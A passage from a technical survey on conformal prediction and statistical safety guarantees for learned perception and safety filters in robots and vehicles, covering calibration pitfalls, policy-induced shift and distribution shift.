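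Engineers also have to choose the target error rate before they look at the scores. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare conformal prediction with the holdout method, which fixes a threshold and then counts its misses on fresh data. If a detector misses six of 598 fresh hazards, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 2%. The conformal guarantee does not cover an error rate chosen after counting the misses, and Dietrich and colleagues note that an earlier paper used it this way. They correct this with a union bound over every possible number of misses, which in this example would raise the bound on the miss rate from 2% to about 3.6%.

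A similar problem arises if a company keeps adding hazards to its calibration set and recomputing the threshold. The 95% confidence then applies to each threshold separately. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a correction designed for one fixed sample size will fail infinitely often as the set grows. They give a correction that covers all sample sizes at once. With it, a 2% miss rate with 95% confidence would need at least 355 hazards before the first usable threshold, instead of 149.

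Interval models keep the probability of safety separate from the confidence that the intervals are correct. If the result is 99% safety with 95% confidence, the combined guarantee is only about 94%, because nothing is known about safety when the intervals are wrong.

### Why no useful method covers every state

Even with a lucky calibration set, a filter can fail badly in particular states. Vovk proves that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can give a guarantee for each individual state or detector input.

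Suppose a method outputs label sets that contain the true label with probability at least 98% at every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. If inputs are continuous, so that no single input has positive probability, then at almost every input the label set includes "unsafe" with probability at least 98%, even when the input is safe. A filter that accepts only {safe} would therefore refuse at least 98% of actions. For a state estimate, the corresponding error bound is infinite with high probability.

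The reason is that a finite calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question. For any safe input, we can imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in a tiny region around that input, where every case is a hazard. If the region is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly be the same in both worlds, so the method will give the same answers in both. The method must include "unsafe" in its answers throughout the region in the second world, so it also does so in the real one.

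Assuming that such sudden changes don't occur avoids the problem. Interval models do this when they limit how much the detection rate can vary within a bin.

### Groups of states, and rare hazards

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a weaker requirement, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of all cases. Raising the overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the failures fall into a single group, 0.5% of all cases is at most 5% of that group. But this requires at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19, and usually a much larger error bound. For groups as small as 1%, it requires at least 1,999 cases. Barber and colleagues prove that if the groups can be arbitrary, no distribution-free method does essentially better than this crude solution.

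By the same arithmetic, a filter can miss a rare kind of hazard much more often than it misses hazards on average. If one kind makes up a share s of all hazards, an average miss rate of d allows a miss rate of up to d/s for that kind. With d = 2%, a filter can miss 20% of the hazards of a kind that makes up 10% of the total, and all of them if the kind makes up only 2%. The 15.3% miss rate for block hazards in the maze is an example.

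Vovk proves that engineers can get a guarantee within each group they name in advance by calibrating each group separately. Hazard-only thresholds are a simple case, and the regions in state-dependent error bounds use the same idea.

A filter has no label showing which kind of hazard an action would be, so it has to apply the lowest of the separate thresholds. The kind that the detector recognises worst then largely determines how many safe actions the filter refuses. Each kind also needs its own data. With ten kinds of hazard, an average bound of 2% for each kind requires at least 490 hazards, 49 of each. Having 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once requires 263 of each kind, or 2,630 in total. A kind of hazard that nobody has listed gets no guarantee of its own.

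The groups may also overlap, as "dusk", "rain" and "sharp bend" do. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing an error bound for every group with enough data. For a new case, they use the largest bound among the groups it belongs to.

This works well only if the collection of groups is simple enough. They measure its complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For all balls in m dimensions it is m + 1, which gives 3 for offset and heading but 193 for the 192-number planner latent. With the latent, their result that the bounds are close to the best possible would probably require hundreds of thousands of calibration cases, if each group makes up at least a tenth of the total.

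### One step or a whole run

A filter that misses each hazard with probability 2% might face 50 hazards in a run. The union bound on the probability of at least one miss is 50 × 2% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. The true probability depends on how the misses are distributed across runs. It is 2% if the filter misses all 50 hazards in 2% of runs and none in the rest, 64% if the misses are independent, and 100% if every run contains exactly one miss.

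A planner may propose far fewer hazards than that. If the 2% applies to every hazard it proposes, the probability of a miss during the run is at most 2% times the expected number of hazards. With an average of five hazards per run, the limit is 10%. But the filter's theorem does not include this average, which depends on the planner and needs separate evidence. An episode in the maze test can last 60 actions, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing about a complete episode.

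Giving each run a single score avoids summing failure probabilities over steps. For a total failure probability of 10% over 20 steps, a finite bound then requires at least nine runs, compared with at least 199 if each step has its own bound.

Whole-run calibration still needs more labelled data than calibrating on single images, because a run counts as one example however many images it contains. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labelled images from 20 runs. This gives 20 scores, and a bound equal to the largest of them fails in a new run with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. If the 1,000 images were independent, they would support a bound that fails on a single new image with probability 0.1%.

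Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, get smaller bounds from whole runs by subtracting an allowance at each step instead of multiplying by a weight, as Cleaveland and colleagues do. The score of a run with errors e₁ to e_T is

R = max(|e₁| − r₁, …, |e_T| − r_T),

and if C is the conformal bound on R, the error at step t is at most C + r_t. An optimisation program chooses the allowances on separate runs so that their sum is as small as possible while they still cover the required number of runs. If it chooses 0.1 and 0.4 for a two-step run, and calibration on new runs gives C = 0.05, the bounds are 0.15 and 0.45. Across three synthetic data sets and one real one, the resulting regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of the best earlier method.

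Engineers can also choose what counts as a failed run. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) consider teams of robots in which a set number may exceed their error bounds. If at least four out of five robots must track a target accurately throughout a mission, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' largest errors. The method allows the robots' errors to be strongly dependent because each mission supplies only one score. Cherenson and Panagou calibrate each class of robot separately and use Vovk's binomial rule, so each guarantee holds with a chosen confidence for the particular calibration set used.

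The length of a run matters as much as the percentage. Geng and colleagues analysed racing-car runs that lasted five seconds. An hour contains 720 such periods, so a 95% guarantee for each would allow an average of 36 periods per hour in which an error exceeds its bound, even if every period resembled the calibration runs. Many of these errors might be harmless, but the theorem does not cover them.

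### Adding the parts of a system

The detector is only one part of the system, so its error probability is only part of the total. Suppose the toy car's dynamics are also uncertain, and its next offset is 0.5y − 0.5e + v, where v is the error of the dynamics model. Calibration on whole runs gives bounds of 0.2 on |e| and 0.1 on |v|, each with a failure probability of 2%. If the size of the offset is at most r, then after one step it is at most 0.5r + 0.1 + 0.1. Over repeated steps this limit approaches 0.4, so the car stays in its lane as long as both bounds hold.

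The car must also stop if something blocks the lane. Suppose the detector for this predicate misses a blocked lane at some point in at most 1% of runs. A run can go wrong only if at least one of the three bounds fails, so the total failure probability is at most

2% (perception) + 2% (dynamics) + 1% (predicate) = 5%.

Adding the three probabilities doesn't require independence, but they must all refer to the same runs. A 1% miss rate per hazard must first be multiplied by the expected number of hazards in a run. If each bound holds with 95% confidence over its calibration data, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. For 95% confidence in the total, each bound needs about 98.3%.

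If the engineers record both e and v in the same runs, they can use one conformal bound to cover both errors, instead of adding the failure probabilities of two separate bounds. They score each run by the larger of |e|/0.2 and |v|/0.1, with the two scales fixed on earlier data, and bound this joint score with a failure probability of 4%. This needs at least 24 runs, while two separate 2% bounds need at least 49 each. The joint score also gives tighter bounds if large values of e and v tend to occur in the same runs.

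Assumptions that a proof treats as certain may also need a share of the budget. The theorem of Mootz and colleagues assumes that braking from a recoverable state always brings the ball safely to rest. In all 2,500 braking manoeuvres they checked, the ball stopped and had no later contact. If this were the only evidence and the manoeuvres were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.12% per manoeuvre at 95% confidence, which gives up to a 7% chance of at least one failure in 60 manoeuvres. In the maze, the simple physics of a ball at rest makes such a rate implausible. A car that brakes on an unknown surface would need a separate argument that braking is safe.

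The four approaches differ in which parts they treat as random and which they cover in the worst case:

| | Random | Worst case | Proved | Only tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contracts | The test images | Every permitted estimate in every state of the invariant | The system never leaves the invariant if every estimate conforms | Conformance of the real network |
| Measured bounds with reachability | The calibration runs and the new run | Every error within the bounds, at every step | A new run stays in the reachable sets with the chosen probability, averaged over calibration sets | New runs resemble the calibration runs; the dynamics model is right |
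| Interval models | The labelled images and the detector's outputs during a run | Every error rate in the intervals and every next state the model leaves open | A lower limit on the probability of a safe run, with a chosen confidence | Images are independent; misses depend only on the current state; rates vary little within a bin |
| Calibrated detectors | The calibration hazards and the new hazard | Every recoverable state from which the backup policy may start | The filter misses a new hazard with at most the chosen probability, on average | Safety over a whole run; miss rates for particular kinds of hazard; the backup policy works |

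## Does closing the loop invalidate the calibration data?

Conformal guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. In a closed loop, the controller's actions affect the new cases because they help determine where the camera takes its next image. Calibration data therefore describe the network's errors under the controller used to collect them, and the guarantee may no longer hold if engineers use the measured bound to change that controller.

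*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem for a walking robot that draws boxes around the obstacles it detects. Engineers run the robot in several rooms, measure how far the boxes fall short of the real obstacles, and enlarge the boxes to match. The robot then plans around the larger boxes, so it takes different paths and sees the obstacles from other angles, where the errors may be larger. Data from the new paths would give a new error bound, which would change the paths again. This change in the data is called a policy-induced shift because it results from a change in the policy, the rule for choosing actions.

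### Random actions and a planner's choices

Suppose engineers calibrate a safety filter on hazards that arose from random actions, and then use it to check a planner that looks for the shortest path. The filter misses 1% of head-on collisions and 11% of collisions in which the robot clips a corner. Short paths often clip corners, which random actions rarely do.

| | Hazards from random actions | Missed | Hazards from the planner | Missed |
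|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 900 | 9 | 200 | 2 |
| Clipping a corner | 100 | 11 | 800 | 88 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |

The detector, the threshold and the room are the same in both cases, yet the miss rate is more than four times as high.

A planner that compares many options can do worse still. If it considers 100 hazardous shortcuts and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, there is an 87% chance that the filter misses at least one. If the shortcuts are faster than any safe route, the planner will then choose one that the filter missed.

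The same could happen to the maze filters that Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes. If half of a planner's hazards involved the block, and the filter on the planner latent still missed 15.3% of those hazards, it would miss at least 7.6% of all the planner's hazards.

### When a safety margin causes the errors

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go. The error is in the model of the dynamics, not in the camera. A machine at position x must keep x at or above 0. Its model predicts that a command u moves it at velocity u, but it actually moves at velocity −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1, and each run lasts two seconds.

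During calibration, the command is always −0.3. This moves the real machine away from 0, so every run is safe, and the model's error stays below about 1.34 in 90% of runs. Engineers build a new controller that uses 1.34 as its safety margin. To stay clear of 0, it starts with positive commands between 0.84 and 1.34, but these drive the real machine towards 0. The model's error is above 2.5 from the start, and every run leaves the safe region in less than a second.

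A larger margin would not help, because at x = 0 any margin r produces a command of r and an error of 2r.

The example is extreme, and an engineer who looked at the calibration data would see that the error was always at least twice the size of the command. But the conformal calculation uses only the size of the error, which gave no sign of a problem.

### Calibrating the controller that will be used

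Engineers can avoid the circle by fixing the network, the control rule and any margins before they collect calibration data. They then record whole runs that start independently under the intended conditions. Data collected under the controller being analysed are called on-policy data. If engineers verify that same controller, a new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so collecting the data this way makes the runs exchangeable.

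Geng and colleagues' controllers never used the computed reachable sets, so the analysis could not change how the cars behaved.

The steps within a run are still strongly dependent, because each error affects the next state. This doesn't invalidate the calibration when each run has a single score, because the ranking argument compares only those scores. In the toy loop, the score is the run's largest error. The starting offset and the sequence of light and road conditions determine every image, estimate and action in the run, and therefore this error. If engineers draw the starting offset and conditions independently for each run, the largest errors of different runs are independent too.

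The method stops working if the controller changes after calibration, so engineers who adjust the controller when verification fails need new runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also object that if the controller is fixed in advance, the bound cannot shape it, even when that is the bound's purpose.

Guessing a margin and then testing it sometimes works. For example, engineers can choose a margin of 0.3, record runs with that margin already in the controller, and accept it if the calibrated bound is at most 0.3. With Vovk's binomial rule at 95% confidence, they accept a margin that is too small with probability at most 5% per attempt. If the bound is higher than 0.3, they try a larger margin on new runs. In the example with the reversed command, no positive margin would pass.

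### Where exchangeability is only assumed

Many latent-state methods do not collect on-policy runs. The latent planner of Nath and colleagues takes its bound on one-step prediction errors from expert runs and applies it at every step of its own plans. This requires the error at each step to have the same distribution as in the expert data, but the procedure does not ensure that the planner's fifth step, for example, resembles an expert's.

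Mootz and colleagues' closed-loop test is likewise useful evidence about one particular planner, but the 2% bound is not proven to hold for that planner.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that adapts to the world model's prediction errors during operation. Its theorem assumes that calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable, and the paper acknowledges that filtering can violate this assumption if the calibration set contains no recovery actions. This is a serious gap because triggering recovery actions is how a filter changes the machine's behaviour.

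A partial remedy is to keep plans inside the region that the calibration data cover, as Nath and colleagues do with their in-domain set. But the planner may still visit states in that region in different proportions from the calibration runs. Suppose a bound fails in 5% of calibration cases, and these are all the cases in one corner of the region. If the planner's best route runs through that corner, the plan stays inside the region, but the error exceeds the bound at every step in the corner. The errors may also depend on the action, and limiting the states does not limit the actions taken in them.

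### Taking the worst position in each room

Dixit and colleagues calibrate without the controller. They give each room one score, the smallest enlargement that makes the robot's bounding boxes cover every obstacle from every position in the room. A conformal bound on this score holds in a new room whatever path the robot takes, if that room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.

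The worst position can require large boxes, but combining views reduces the space the robot must avoid. Since the bound holds from all positions at once, an obstacle must lie inside the enlarged boxes from every view. The robot can therefore treat only the overlap of boxes from successive views as occupied, and this overlap shrinks as the robot moves.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below every limit tested. With a comparison method that averaged the errors over positions, the rate exceeded every limit.

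Nobody can check every position, so the method uses a fixed sample of positions in each room, which a planner could also use. A robot that views an obstacle from between the sampled positions relies on the errors there being no larger than at the sampled ones. The method also assumes that the obstacles stand still. If people in the room react to the robot, the scene itself depends on the controller.

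### Reweighting the old data

If engineers know how much more often the new controller produces each kind of case, they can correct the old data. In the filter example, clipped corners are eight times as common with the planner as with random actions, and head-on collisions are 2/9 as common. Weighting the misses accordingly gives

(2/9 × 9 + 8 × 11) / 1,000 = 90 / 1,000 = 9%,

which is the planner's miss rate, computed without observing the planner.

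The correction reduces precision because a few cases get most of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted hazards give about as much precision as 155 unweighted ones.

When a machine keeps learning from its own data, its latest policy depends on earlier cases, so the cases are no longer independent draws from known policies. This is feedback covariate shift, in which past data affect which actions the machine chooses, but the outcome of a given action in a given situation follows the same rule as before.

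Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, give the weights for this setting. Take the t past cases and one hypothetical new case, and consider every order in which they could have occurred. Let P(σ) be the likelihood of order σ under the sequence of policies. The weight of case i is

pᵢ = (sum of P(σ) over all orders with case i last) / (sum of P(σ) over all orders).

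The new case comes last, so pᵢ is the probability that case i would have come last. With one fixed old policy, the formula reduces to ordinary weights proportional to the likelihood ratio, which is a case's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With changing policies, the sum quickly becomes too long to compute, since 21 cases can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways. Guo and colleagues approximate it with a table of probabilities in which every row and every column adds up to 1.

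### Conformal Policy Control

Weighting the calibration data gives a risk estimate for one given policy. If engineers estimate the risk of many policies and pick the most ambitious one that appears safe, they tend to pick one whose risk they have underestimated. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration.

They start with a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π whose safety nobody has established. A number β determines how far the machine may depart from the safe policy. In situation x, it takes action a with probability proportional to

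min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which ends badly in 30% of cases, or a detour, which ends badly in 1%. The safe policy takes the shortcut 10% of the time and so has a risk of 3.9%. The optimised policy takes it 80% of the time and has a risk of 24.2%. If the user tolerates a risk of 10%, the largest permitted β is 0.9. The shortcut then gets the value 0.09 and the detour 0.2, so the robot takes the shortcut 0.09/0.29, or 31%, of the time.

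In practice the risks are unknown, so the method estimates them from weighted data. Let lᵢ be the observed loss in case i, B the largest possible loss and α the tolerated risk. Starting from the smallest β, the method increases it as long as

Σ pᵢ lᵢ + p_max B ≤ α.

Here p_max is the largest weight the new case could have, and the second term assumes the worst outcome for that case. The search starts at the safe end because risk need not rise steadily with β, so a bold policy can appear safe by chance even when more cautious ones do not.

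The average loss of the chosen policy is then at most α + max(α, B − α)ε, where ε measures the relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24.

In one experiment, a program tried to improve a prediction model by choosing which data points to label, and some choices violated a constraint. The method kept the violation rate at its 20% target on three data sets, and the model was sometimes more accurate than without the limit. In another experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified protein design task. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With limits above 60%, the method slightly improved the search, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

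The method needs a policy already known to be safe enough, and the probability of each action under both policies. It also needs situations to keep coming from the same distribution. Answering separate questions can meet this requirement, but a moving machine doesn't, because its actions determine its next situation. The natural correction is to weight each run by the product of its steps' likelihood ratios, but these products quickly become extreme. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 60 steps gives a weight of about 56,000, so a single run could dominate the estimate. Weighting can't help at all if the old controller never took the new controller's actions, as in the example with the reversed command.

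Guo and colleagues also point out that the theorem requires the exact weights, whereas the experiments use approximations, and that the theorem controls the risk only on average over calibration sets. They designed their own method to keep the risk of the chosen policy below the limit with high probability, but they prove this only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Neither paper's experiments involve controlling a moving machine.

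### Margins that allow for the next update

For moving machines, a different approach limits how far an update can change the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, alternate between collecting runs and updating the controller. Suppose the current controller uses a margin r_old, and its runs give a calibrated bound q. Suppose also that changing the margin to r raises the score of any run by at most κ|r − r_old|, with the same start and the same random disturbances. The new margin is then large enough if

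r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.

A run that would have scored at most q under the old controller scores at most r under the new one, so the guarantee carries over. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ) if q is at most r_old,
- (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ) if q is larger.

With an old margin of 1, a measured bound of 0.4 and κ = 0.5, the new margin is 0.6. A margin of 0.4 would leave no allowance for the effect of changing the margin. If the next runs again give a bound of 0.4, the margin falls to about 0.47. An old margin of 0.4 and a measured bound of 0.5 require a new margin of 0.6, because increasing the margin may cause larger errors. If κ is 1 or more, the formula may have no solution when the margin has to grow.

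They tested this in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a 90% coverage target and 1,000 runs per update. The predictor ignored the pedestrian's reaction. With the full formula, coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank to about 0.78. Without the κ term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin had settled. This recovery is expected, because a controller that no longer changes produces on-policy data. With a bound measured only once, coverage collapsed and did not recover.

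The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the formula to errors in a dynamics model. In a maze with 17 obstacles and a 90% target, the error stayed within the margin in 66.8% of runs after a single calibration, 87.2% with repeated calibration but no κ term, and 99.8% with the full formula. All three methods still avoided every obstacle. In a pendulum test, a single calibration was enough. A policy-induced shift can invalidate the stated probability without causing an accident, and sometimes the shift is too small to matter.

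Cherenson and Panagou extend the formula to teams of robots, where one group's margin also affects the other groups' errors. In one test, three light and three heavy drones shared a load, and the margins covered the difference between commanded and actual force. From known limits on the disturbances, they derived constants of 0.106 and 0.324, which limit how much the scores can change when the margins change. In simulated missions with different margins but the same random disturbances, no score changed by more than the constants allow. After five updates of 500 missions each, the margins were 0.159 and 1.481 newtons, with coverage of 99.93% and 96.11% against a target of 90%. In a separate test, robots kept a formation among obstacles. Without the shift term, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided.

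All of this depends on κ, which must hold for every run, including unrecorded ones. Deriving κ requires bounds on how strongly the dynamics, the model error and the controller respond to small changes. The value of κ from the general formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if a small difference in position doubles every second, it is 4,096 times as large after 12 seconds. But in the toy loop, each step halves the existing difference, so the effect of a change stays limited.

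Engineers can estimate κ from data instead, but the guarantee then also depends on that estimate. A large κ also slows progress. Cherenson and Panagou used constants of about 10 in the formation test. For a single margin with a constant of 10, each update can close only one eleventh of the gap between the old margin and a smaller measured bound.

A slight change in a camera's position can bring a reflection into view and abruptly change the network's estimate, so there may be no small κ for perception errors.

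### What contracts keep when the route changes

The invariance proof of a perception contract does not depend on how often the machine visits each state. As long as the control rule stays the same, the proof still holds if different traffic or a different destination takes the machine to other parts of the invariant.

Conformance measured in testing is less robust. Suppose the network violates its contract in 0.1% of images in the middle of the lane and 5% near the edge. A car that spends 1% of its time near the edge gets a nonconforming estimate in about 0.15% of images. If a new route raises that share to 20%, the rate rises to about 1.1%, about seven times as high. The proof assumes conformance at every step, and that assumption now fails much more often.

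With a separate error rate for each cell, engineers can see this shift and recompute the total for the new route. They can also use the worst cell's rate, much as they would use the worst position in a room. Interval models have a similar advantage because they assign error rates to states instead of averaging over a route. This is consistent with the braking test by Cleaveland and colleagues, where the bounds held even though the car drove at different speeds than during data collection.

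Position within a cell can still matter, and so can the path taken to reach it, as with Li and colleagues' gate-racing drone. For such a drone, test images from the old route may not represent the new route, even within a single cell.

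## What is left of a bound when the environment changes?

Engineers who calibrate a detector in summer daylight may later use it on November evenings, on roads with different markings, or with a replacement camera. New cases then no longer come from the calibration distribution, even if the controller stays the same. How much of the bound still holds depends on what has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues define covariate shift and label shift, the first two rows of this table. The last row is usually called concept shift.

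| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Does a hazard-only threshold still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | How likely each label is for a given image | More of the driving is at dusk | Not necessarily |
| The frequency of hazards (label shift) | What hazards look like, and what safe cases look like | Obstacles appear more often | Yes |
| The relation between image and truth (concept shift) | Possibly every image | Invisible ice lengthens the stopping distance | Not necessarily |

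### Why a change in hazard frequency does less damage

Suppose a detector is wrong in 2% of safe cases and 30% of hazards. On a motorway where 1% of cases are hazards, its overall error rate is about 2.3%. Near a school where 20% are hazards, the rate is 7.6%. A bound on the overall error rate would fail near the school, but the detector misses 30% of hazards in both places.

The miss-rate bound for a hazard-only threshold still holds under label shift because the ranking argument compares a new hazard only with the calibration hazards. If hazards look the same as before, the new hazard is still exchangeable with the calibration hazards, however common hazards have become. The bound also holds under any change that affects only safe cases, such as a new kind of empty road. Such a change can affect the number of false alarms but not the miss rate.

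If hazards become 20 times as common, a filter that still misses 2% of them lets through 20 times as many per hour. For the miss rate to hold, the mix of hazards must also stay the same, since the rate is an average over all kinds.

More driving at dusk changes this mix, because hazards at dusk may get lower danger scores than those in daylight. Ice changes which cases are hazards. If the car from the earlier example can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. An obstacle at 60 metres is now a hazard, but it produces the same image as before, so the detector still passes it.

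### Recalibrating in the new place

The simplest remedy is to collect new labelled data and recompute the bound, as Geng and colleagues did after blurring the images in their Mountain Car study. This remedy works for all three kinds of change.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and computed label sets from 1,000 calibration images. The sets had the intended coverage on new images from the same clinics, but not on images from two other clinics. Coverage also failed when they changed only the proportions of the labels. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the intended coverage.

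The bound failed when the proportions of the two labels changed because a single threshold was calibrated on both labels together. Calibrating a separate threshold for each label would have avoided this failure.

Recalibration requires a new set of labelled cases for every place, season and sensor. The machine also has no valid bound from the time the environment changes until recalibration is complete.

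### Reweighting needs a known ratio

If only the inputs change, engineers can reweight the old data by likelihood ratios, as they can after a change of controller. Here the ratio is an input's probability in the new environment divided by its probability in the old one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this weighting for conformal prediction. The new bound is the smallest score b for which the cases with scores up to b carry at least a share 1 − a of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new case.

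Suppose the calibration set has 900 daylight images and 100 dusk images, and the error exceeds the bound in 18 of the daylight images and 32 of the dusk images, or 5% overall. On a route where half the driving is at dusk, the error would exceed the bound in (2% + 32%)/2 = 17% of images. To correct for this, engineers give each daylight image a weight of 5/9 and each dusk image a weight of 5, then raise the bound until the images with errors above it carry only 5% of the total weight. The weighted set is about as informative as 360 unweighted images.

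A bound can require much more calibration data when a rare condition becomes more common. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the likelihood ratio is about 21 for one group of cases and 0.99 for the rest, so the group grows from about 0.05% of cases to about 1%. Any guarantee scaled by the largest ratio is then as weak as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. Weighting also makes the actual coverage vary more between calibration sets, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out.

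The guarantee requires the true ratio, which engineers usually have to estimate. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, tested three methods on synthetic data with five input variables and a 90% target. Coverage was 83% to 88% without weights and 91% to 94% with the true weights. Estimated weights gave almost the same coverage as the true ones. When the methods also allowed for uncertainty in the estimated weights, coverage rose to between 95% and 97%, but the prediction bands were wider. The ratio is far easier to estimate for five variables than for a camera image with thousands of pixels, so the result with estimated weights may not carry over to images.

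### When the mix of conditions is unknown

A car that drives through fog, dusk and rain may not know the proportions in advance. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate them from unlabelled images. They train a second network to recognise which group an image belongs to, and average its outputs over a batch of new images. If λₖ is the estimated share of group k, the bound is the smallest b for which

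Σ λₖ mₖ(b)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − a,

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k and mₖ(b) is how many of them have scores of at most b. On a route that is half dusk, the daylight and dusk cases then count equally, whatever their numbers in the calibration set.

The experiments used ImageNet photographs divided into 26 groups, with 100 random mixes of the groups and a 95% coverage target. An ordinary conformal threshold missed the target in some mixes, while the adapted thresholds met it in all of them. A threshold based on the hardest group also met it in every mix, but produced much larger label sets than necessary.

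The guarantee assumes that the new environment is a mixture of groups in the calibration data, and that the second network's average outputs match each group's true share. If that network mistakes a tenth of dusk images for daylight, it will estimate that an all-dusk route is only 90% dusk. The problem is worse if the route has snow and the calibration data doesn't, because the network has to assign the snow images to one of the known groups. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without group labels, which uses the calibration images most similar to the new one. It reached the target in most of the mixes, but it has no proven guarantee.

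### A penalty for an unspecified change

Sometimes engineers can say only that the new environment is not very different. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If it is at most r, a bound with coverage 1 − a in the old environment has coverage of at least 1 − a − r in the new one. The proof has two steps:

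1. Take any one calibration set, which fixes the bound b. "The new score is at most b" is an event, so its probability in the new environment is at most r lower than in the old one.
2. Average over all calibration sets. In the old environment this average is at least 1 − a, so in the new one it is at least 1 − a − r.

Clarke and Stellato (2026) prove this in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* for software that decides when to stop an optimisation program, but the same argument applies to a camera. With a = 0.05 and r = 0.1, coverage could fall from 95% to 85%, which would triple the failure probability from 5% to 15%.

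Engineers can compensate in advance by calibrating with a failure probability of a − r. For r = 0.03 and a 95% target, they would calibrate at 98%, which requires at least 49 cases. For r = 0.1 they would need a negative failure probability, so no finite bound can guarantee 95%.

The distance between environments must be calculated for whatever counts as one case, such as a single image or a whole run. If two environments differ by r = 0.01 for a single image, they can differ by 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for a run of 100 independent images.

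It is also hard to find r. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing both probability densities. The distance can be much larger than the harm. For example, a new camera that makes every image slightly brighter could produce only images that never occurred before. The distance would then be 1, even if the network's errors hardly changed.

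*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) accounts for small changes in the error by enlarging the bound and for large ones by lowering the coverage. Suppose the new camera changes the network's error by at most 0.05 in 98% of cases and by any amount in the other 2%. Engineers can calibrate at 97% and add 0.05 to the bound. A new error can exceed the enlarged bound only if the old error exceeded the original bound or the case is among the 2%, so coverage is still at least 95%. Someone still has to justify the 0.05 and the 2%.

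In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) object that total variation cannot show how the loss of coverage depends on the chosen a. They use the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far the scores move, and separate the effect of new inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and labels. Training the network to reduce this distance brought the coverage gap down to 3.2% on six data sets, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

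### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the environment changes. It adjusts the bound after every step, depending on whether the last bound held. Let a be the target failure rate and aₜ the failure rate used to compute the bound at step t. The update is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(a − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a = 0.2 and η = 0.05, each failure lowers aₜ by 0.04, which makes the next bound more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.01.

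Over T steps, the failure rate differs from a by at most (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + η)/(ηT). If aₜ starts at 0.2, this bound is 17/T. After 600 steps the failure rate must be between about 17% and 23%, but after 50 steps the theorem allows anything from 0% to 54%.

This guarantee applies to a long-run average, so the failures can all occur in the most dangerous places. On an easy stretch of road, the rule shrinks the bound until failures return. If fog then appears suddenly, the car enters it with a bound that is too small.

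The method also requires feedback after each step on whether the bound held. A car's true distance from an obstacle is seldom known, and if a filter blocks an action, nobody learns whether that action would have been hazardous.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the filter's own next estimate in place of the missing ground truth. The filter relies on a learned safety value, which should be positive if a backup policy can still keep the system safe. Before each action, the filter predicts what this value will be afterwards. When the next image arrives, it computes the value again and counts any shortfall from the prediction as an error. The adaptive rule uses past errors to set a margin, and the backup policy takes over when the predicted value minus this margin is too low.

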